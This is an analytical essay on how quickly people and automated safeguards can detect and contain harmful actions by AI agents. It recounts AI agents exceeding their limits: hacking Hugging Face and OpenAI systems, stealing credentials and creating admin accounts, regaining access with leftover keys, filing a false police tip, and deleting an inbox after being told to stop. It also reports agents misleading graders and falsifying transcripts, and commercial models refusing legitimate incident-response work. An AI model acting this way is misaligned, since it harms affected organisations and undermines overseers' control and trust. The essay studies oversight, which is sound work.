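The agents' own behavior also helped limit the damage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. The agents had a narrow goal. Apart from credentials, source code and some operational records, they took five datasets connected with the tests they were trying to pass. Fortune reports that whenever they tried a destructive command on Hugging Face's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. An intruder with the same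 access who wanted to cause damage could have done far more harm in 58 hours.

### Reading 17,000 events

Cutting off the agents stopped the harm from growing, but Hugging Face still had to learn what they had done, especially which credentials they had taken. Until it knew that, it couldn't be sure they had no way back in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company gave the log of more than 17,000 events to its own AI agents, which built a timeline, listed the exposed credentials and separated real damage from false trails. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. If that estimate is right, AI made the investigation roughly ten times faster, though Hugging Face didn't run a comparison.

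Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

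The refusals are a small example of a safeguard adding to the total delay. Commercial AI companies have good reasons to refuse requests full of attack code, and Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against such safeguards. It advises other companies to choose and test a model before they need one, as does Lee.

The agents had left pieces of test code all over Hugging Face's systems. Lee writes that even with AI analysis, responders couldn't tell them apart from real rootkits (programs that give an intruder hidden control of a machine), so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was slower than deleting a few files, but responders didn't have to work out which code was malicious.

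### Finding the owner

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. It knew that autonomous agents had carried it out, but not which model they ran on or who operated them. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI had plenty of logs. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites four people familiar with the company's practices who said it often runs several fast tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

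On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were attacking the company itself. This alert finally led OpenAI to its own agents, though nobody had yet connected the activity with Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, two of which it had already replaced. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

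Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Each company knew part of what had happened, and they shared their findings nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI.

The delay in attribution probably did little further harm to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but it left the models running at OpenAI. On July 19, agents in a separate test run found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI might have found and removed that material if it had learned on July 13 what its agents had been doing.

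Slow attribution can also be politically dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For a week, Hugging Face and the authorities did not know who owned the agents behind the attack. The owner turned out to be an American company that was willing to come forward, which responders can't rely on in future incidents.

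### From the alert to the last shutdown

July 19 is also this episode's best test of how people perform once an alert reaches them. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37.

In that time, the agents did most of their recorded damage to OpenAI's own systems. Starting at 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved the challenge the test had set.

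Five and a half hours is quick by security industry standards, but it was still too slow. Pausing the runs within half an hour of the alert, as OpenAI's newer rules expect for the most serious cases, would have stopped the agents about two hours before they started reading the secrets. To do that, staff would have had to judge the alert serious at once. The responders on June 27 also had an alert and time to think about it.

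Stopping the test was easier than stopping the models. Early on July 20, responders closed 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models and locked away the weights, the files that contain a trained model. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main research model. On July 29, it found another version from the same family in light use and shut it down.

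After OpenAI knew it had a problem, it took ten days to find every running copy of its own model on its own computers. The company is now developing tools to let responders stop tests across the organisation by type of task or agent. There is no sign that the last version did anything harmful during those ten days, but if it had been spreading, the calculation for a single missed copy would have applied.

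### One form on a police website

A single action can be harder to find than the attack on Hugging Face, which left thousands of traces. Since July, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

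In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

In this incident, one agent filled in one form, which was not too fast for people to keep up with. There was no outage or rush of failed attempts that would have set off an alarm, and the police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip. Only Anthropic could easily have found out, by checking what its model had done.

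The two-month delay seems to have mattered little, because the harm didn't grow and nobody is known to have acted on the tip. It would have mattered much more if detectives had followed up, or if the model had submitted a thousand tips. The formula for steady harm allows a practically unlimited delay for one ignored message, but Anthropic couldn't have known beforehand that the police would ignore it.

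A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, ended earlier, when a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program, refused an agent's code. The code needed the maintainer's approval, so the speed of detection didn't matter, and the maintainer could refuse it without knowing whose agent had written it. The police website, by contrast, accepted messages from anyone, as a tip line has to.

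### The PHP flaws

Defenders can also begin responding before an attack if they find the weakness first. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

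Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

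People made the main decisions here, apparently in time. They had several advantages over OpenAI's responders. They knew about the danger before any incident, so they didn't have to detect one. The warning was public, so it reached everyone who could act on it. They could install a fix or restrict a website without knowing who might attack. Website owners could also gain time by making their sites less available, which they were willing to do for a few days.

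This case is a poor basis for generalising. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit a typical flaw about a week before a fix exists, and CrowdStrike found that attackers had used 42% of the flaws it studied before anyone disclosed them. The PHP researchers were ahead of attackers, which is less common. The good news of October 26 also came only five days after the fixes. Intruders go undiscovered for a median of 14 days, so a quiet break-in that week could easily have gone unnoticed at the time.

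### Neglect or luck

The step with the longest delay varied between incidents. When agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, in June and again in July, the longest delay was between detection and containment. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it was in finding the owner, and with the police tip, it was in detection.

| Incident | Detection | From detection to containment | Owner identified after |
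|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package service, June 26 | About 1 day | 8 days | About 1 day |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 11 | Within about 2 days | Unknown, but at most 2 days | 9 days |
| Agents attack OpenAI's research systems, July 19 | Same day | 5.5 hours until responders began stopping the tests | Same day |
| Claude sends a false police tip, July | Up to 2 months | Nothing left to contain | Up to 2 months |

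One reading is that the delays came from ordinary neglect. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May and let the matter drop. In June they understood what was happening and let the test continue. In July the people in charge didn't know what their colleagues had already found. At Hugging Face, software recognised the attack, but nobody had set it up to wake anyone. All of these failures could have happened with slower machines, and companies know how to fix them by paging staff at weekends, giving someone clear authority to stop a test, and making sure warnings reach the next team.

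OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for. Paging someone also doesn't ensure a response. On June 27, an alert reached the right people, and they decided to do nothing.

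The other reading is that the companies were lucky to find out at all. OpenAI discovered the takeover of its package service because the agents overloaded it. It discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack because other agents set off an alarm on July 19 and both companies happened to hold the same stolen credentials. If the agents had used the service a little less heavily, or had left no files on that outside account, the delays would probably have been longer. On this view, better procedures would help companies handle the alerts they get, but wouldn't help with incidents that trigger no alert.

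How easily an agent is noticed depends partly on what it is trying to do. OpenAI found that the agents had sometimes tried to mislead the software that graded their tests, but found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. These agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Agents trying to stay hidden from people might be more like the spies in Mandiant's figures, who went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

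Hugging Face says the noise also hindered the defenders, because the many failed attempts made the successful ones hard to see. A quieter agent would have set off fewer alarms but left a shorter log to search, and it isn't obvious which effect would have been larger. Lee suggests planting fake credentials and systems so that detection depends less on noise. Agents can't easily distinguish these from real ones, and legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so a single attempt to use one is a strong sign of trouble.

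In the incidents we know about, most of the lost time was due to neglect. The June takeover took nine days to contain, eight of them after an alert, and Hugging Face might have saved much of a weekend with a phone call. But we can't tell from these incidents how often others go unnoticed. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar attacks as agents become more capable.

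Later discoveries also suggest that the full extent of an incident can take months to come to light. In September 2026, after OpenAI had published its technical report, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the company's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently probed the site for weaknesses as early as May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had disclosed the use of a stolen credential to look for a file that day, but that the probing seemed to go further. There was no evidence of a breach in May.

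The same report describes malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' involvement only after the Nightingale Collective, an outside AI safety group, had found it. By then OpenAI had spent weeks examining its agents' behaviour and had every reason to be thorough, but outsiders were still finding things it had missed.

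## What a human supervisor can do in time

An alert helps only if the person who gets it can do something useful in the time left. OpenAI's staff understood the alert of June 27 and still let the test continue. Supervisors have to react to the signal, understand the situation and judge whether to stop something valuable. People can react to a familiar signal in seconds, but they need at least minutes to understand an unfamiliar situation. Judging whether to stop may take anywhere from a minute to a week, depending on how certain the supervisor wants to be and who else has to agree.

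### Taking back the wheel

Some of the best measurements of reaction time come from partly self-driving cars, which hand control back to the driver when they meet something they can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals when a warning or a hazard required them to take over. The time they took to brake, steer or press a button averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 results. A car at 30 metres a second travels about 82 metres in that time.

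Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, and in general people took over faster when the situation was more urgent. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds later when they could only see the warning than when they could hear or feel it, and having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds. Drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. Age made no consistent difference.

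People could keep up with very fast systems if they only had to react. Even for Slammer, the expected damage stays finite if the mean delay is under about 12 seconds. But drivers already know what a hazard looks like and what the brake does. Most were also in simulators (only five studies used a real car), where they probably expected something to happen. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

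Zhang and colleagues add that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still steer into a lorry in the next lane. Earlier reviews that they summarize concluded that less than seven seconds of warning is too little for a fully distracted driver, and that ten seems adequate. Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time, and driving is a task that most adults have practised for years.

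### The rescuer who is out of practice

Understanding takes longer still in a factory or a power station. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied people who supervise automated industrial plants. She noted that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, including rescuing the plant when the automation fails.

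Bainbridge describes operators who ran a plant by hand and would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This let them build up predictions and decisions they would need later, which a screen of current readings doesn't provide. An operator who has only been watching the automation lacks this background and has to act on minimal information in an emergency. Preparing to run a familiar plant could take Bainbridge's operators as long as OpenAI gives its staff to judge an alarm.

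Skills also fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After enough time spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and may be unable to tell whether a problem comes from the plant or from their own corrections. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice. She also worried that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

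Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert them to trouble, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may also hide the early signs of trouble by compensating for them until the problem is beyond control.

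Over-trust is harder to fix, because trusting the machine is often reasonable. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company already doubted human judgement, it isn't clear why the person's opinion should prevail.

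Her recommendations depended on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, the operator can shut it down manually. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practiced on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

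### One minute to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer because its equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

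The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew broke no rules, but they had only a minute to decide and were relying on a screen they had been trained to trust, so their approval added very little to the computer's judgement.

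Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before Patriot could fire. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found a US Navy F-18 where the ballistic missile was supposed to be.

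Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had warned about the automatic mode in 1992. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

Besides having little time, Patriot crews saw far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If Patriot mistook just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, its crews would get as many false missile warnings as real ones. A crew that trusted the warnings would be wrong half the time, even though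 the system identified almost every aircraft correctly.

Still, the automation did what the Army bought it to do. The Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Hawley accepts that intercepting ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for a person to control directly. After the second accident, the Air Force let Patriot units fire only with its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of action, though luckily no more missiles came.

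### Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a secret command centre when satellites reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and soon five. Petrov recalled that everyone was in shock for 15 seconds, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Less than five minutes after the alert began, he judged it false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for a launch.

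"I was only 50/50," Petrov later said in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). He knew that the satellite system had flaws, and ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak because radar could detect missiles only well after launch, but it was independent of the satellites.

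The Patriot crew had no such independent source. Their only check was the electronic challenge, and they took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, whereas Petrov's radar showed no missiles, which pointed to a false alarm. The crew also believed that waiting might kill them, while Petrov could report a false alarm without setting off anything irreversible. Waiting would have helped in both cases, but only because both alarms were false. If an anti-radiation missile really had been approaching, a crew that waited might have died.

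Petrov may also have mattered less than the usual account suggests. The alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, told the same reporters that Soviet leaders would in any case have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, a rule set in advance was also a safeguard against the false alarm starting a war.

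### Approving an agent's next step

People who supervise AI agents usually get a long series of small requests, nearly all harmless, and rarely a single major alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

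Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. They may reject many of these because they want something different rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to read the plans.

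Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked far more of the same commands.

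*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers under much better conditions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and had no other tasks. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who didn't see the agent copy the rows.

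The volunteers saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

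More information helped, but it took about twice as long to read. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, though with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers with either of the two fuller displays approved 7 unsafe requests out of 30.

On the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took an action about every 11 seconds. Hossain's volunteers needed 16 seconds to judge even a short description, and they did it badly. At 33 seconds each, that day's 7,677 actions would take 71 hours to review, so three people would have to work around the clock. If the volunteers' error rate carried over, these reviewers would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

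Evidence from ordinary work supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews, by 400 people, of code that AI agents submitted to software projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They could have been learning that the agents were reliable, but better agents are unlikely to explain the rise, because it followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Approval of human programmers' code fell in the same projects over the same period.

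*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of approval requests. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

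Asking a person for approval more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second produces a worse result despite having more human oversight, because the tired reviewer starts approving everything. This result comes from a model, not an experiment on people, but it fits what Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests.

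*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening (being "on the loop"). This saves their attention for the moments that need it, provided they notice those moments in time.

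### Deciding beforehand

One might argue that a person who can't follow each action has no real control. On this view, to control a system, a person must be able to change what it does in response to what it is doing. If it acts too fast to follow, the person learns of each action too late. If they approve actions they don't understand, their approval doesn't depend on whether the action is harmful, and the system would behave much the same without them. They would have no control but would still be blamed when something went wrong. The Army's inquiry into the F-18 recommended a reprimand for the tactical director.

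This is a good argument against requiring people to approve every action of a fast system, but it fails against human control in general, because people don't have to exercise control while the system is acting. Suppose a shopkeeper gives an agent a card with a $500 daily limit, denies it access to the payroll, and sets it to stop after three declined payments. The shopkeeper has then decided the most the agent can spend in a day, even if they sleep through everything it does. The cap on how many addresses a machine may contact limits the spread of a worm that nobody has noticed in the same way.

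This kind of control depends on people setting useful limits. Yan (2026) tested whether they do, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In a third group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user.

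The people who set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action, mainly because they decided so little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in their group at the time. Yet they felt as much in control as the other groups.

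The rules worked as written. "Never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, and "allow" rules let 15 through. The overreach was mild and the assistant wasn't real, so people might commit to firmer rules when the stakes are higher. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, it is plausible that people find it hard to commit to a firm rule, because they can then no longer judge each case on its merits.

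Professional programmers readily set rules in advance for what an agent may do, but those rules often give up control. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written standing permissions for commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

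A limit also has to be one the system can't ignore. Yan describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction worked only if the agent followed it, whereas the bank enforces the spending limit on the shopkeeper's card. Even enforced limits can leave gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, and that they can go beyond the task while staying within their permissions. A rule about approved recipients would not have stopped the agent with the invoices.

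People also have to remember what the limits they set on a system do. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby was a sound limit to set in advance, and it worked until someone under pressure lifted it without realizing what would happen.

Security chiefs at the RSAC conference in March 2026 disagreed about whether people should approve the steps a company takes to defend itself. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza of Google Cloud considered human approval too slow for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith of Vodafone said her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal had already removed people from some decisions where confidence was high.

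Others were more cautious. Erez Yalon of the security firm Checkmarx thought many organizations were too immature to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, a British lender, wouldn't let an agent lead the defence today, but wants to make it possible because criminals will use the technology too. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about when a company knows enough to hand over a decision.

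Randall Degges of the security firm Snyk proposed a test for when an AI can act without human supervision. A company would log the AI's decisions, have a person say whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement approached 100%. This is a reasonable start, but overall agreement can be high even if the AI makes disastrous mistakes in rare cases. A program that approved everything would agree with Claude Code's users 97% of the time. A better test would measure agreement on dangerous cases separately and use reviewers who weren't already tired.

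Sorting decisions by what happens if they are wrong would also help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo an action. People could then focus on the few actions they can't reverse, and on plans, which they evidently read. They could also decide in advance when to stop something valuable. If OpenAI had decided in May that any test would halt when its agents gained administrator rights, nobody would have had to weigh the test's value on June 27, though the company would have had to accept some needless halts.

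## Automated safeguards and their errors

An automated safeguard enforces limits that people set in advance, even when those people are busy or asleep. It blocks, slows, stops or reverses a system's actions without waiting for a person. There are eight common kinds, and which one a company needs depends on where it would otherwise lose time.

### Which delay each safeguard removes

The faulty agent in the earlier example deletes 50 customer records a second. The company can tolerate losing 100,000 records, so it has 33 minutes to stop the agent.

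A permission limit prevents harm from starting. If the agent's account can't delete records, nobody has to detect a deletion or decide how to respond. The limit has to sit outside the model. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a gate, a separate program that refuses forbidden requests. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried a forbidden purge command with every credential it could find, including an administrator's from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. In 60 runs with no gate and a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary four times. No forbidden request got past the gate, but these numbers are small and the study's preset analysis was inconclusive.

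Reviewing actions before they are carried out can also stop harm before it begins, but it adds a short delay. A reviewer, usually a second AI model, reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost about two cents per task. Hossain's volunteers needed 16 to 39 seconds for similar decisions.

Live monitoring speeds up detection. If software detects the deletions after ten seconds, the company has lost only 500 records, but it will lose another 90,000 if staff then take half an hour to decide what to do. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older monitors, which check activity against fixed thresholds, with AI agents that fetch more logs when something looks wrong and can begin containment in near real time. These agents also take over some of the deciding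 and acting.

A rate limit does not change the total delay, but it gives people more time. At five deletions a second, the agent would need five and a half hours to reach the threshold. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes how attackers can use loops to run up an agent's bills. A spending limit helps against this by capping the total cost.

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too far. A breaker set to trip at 1,000 deletions would stop the agent after 20 seconds without anyone having to decide. It would not stop a harm that leaves the measured quantity normal, such as one false tip to the police.

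Automatic isolation cuts a suspect machine or agent off from the network without waiting for someone to act on an alarm. This stops the harm from spreading, but an agent already running on the database server could keep deleting data.

Automatic shutdown when nobody answers an alert limits how long people have to decide. With a five-minute limit, the agent would delete about 15,000 records before it stopped. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unattended Claude Code cloud run that has had too many actions blocked waits until someone opens the session and answers. Waiting is safe in that case because the agent does nothing until it gets an answer, whereas the deleting agent would keep deleting records.

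Rollback restores an earlier state. It doesn't shorten the total delay, but it raises the harm threshold, because the company can tolerate losing records that it can restore. If the company copied its database every hour, it could undo the deletions and lose only the legitimate changes made since the last copy. Rollback can't retrieve records that the agent has emailed to strangers.

### An agent that handles its own incidents

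The system in *AIR* combines several of these safeguards. A developer writes each rule in three parts: the tool whose use triggers a check, a plain-language description of the harm, and a remedy. In one example, whenever the agent runs Python code, it checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a rule that blocks any later plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

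The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, with 1,210 risky tasks. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed, so the results cover only the cases where harm occurred.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented | Average time to detect | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 repairable | 535 | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
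| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Browser agent | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

Success rates were above 90% at every stage, but 445 of the 567 coding incidents (78%) involved irreversible harm, such as the agent posting sensitive files online. These incidents came from 18 of the 25 categories of coding task. The system could only end the task and try to prevent a repeat.

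The agent takes no new step while it checks the last one, so a seven-second check does little harm in itself. But one step can run a whole program, so a script that deletes a database may have finished before the check begins.

The checks also made safe tasks take about 1.4 times as long. The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks. With a sample of 85, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5% of tasks. *AIR* reports no false-alarm test for the coding agent.

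Developers wrote the rules from the test sets' own lists of risks, so the results mainly show how well the system handles incidents that someone has foreseen. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate for the coding agent fell to 85%. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that missed other dangerous objects. Some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

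A harder problem is that the agent that caused the incident also judges whether there was one. That may be good enough to catch a careless slip, but an agent that has misunderstood what its user wants could easily misjudge the result for the same reason.

### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code uses a separate reviewer to check the agent's actions. A fast filter first decides whether to flag each action that could do real damage. If it flags one, the reviewing model reasons at more length before deciding whether to block the action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a harmful action.

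The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a safeguard wrongly flags. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% for its automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The reviewer missed nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

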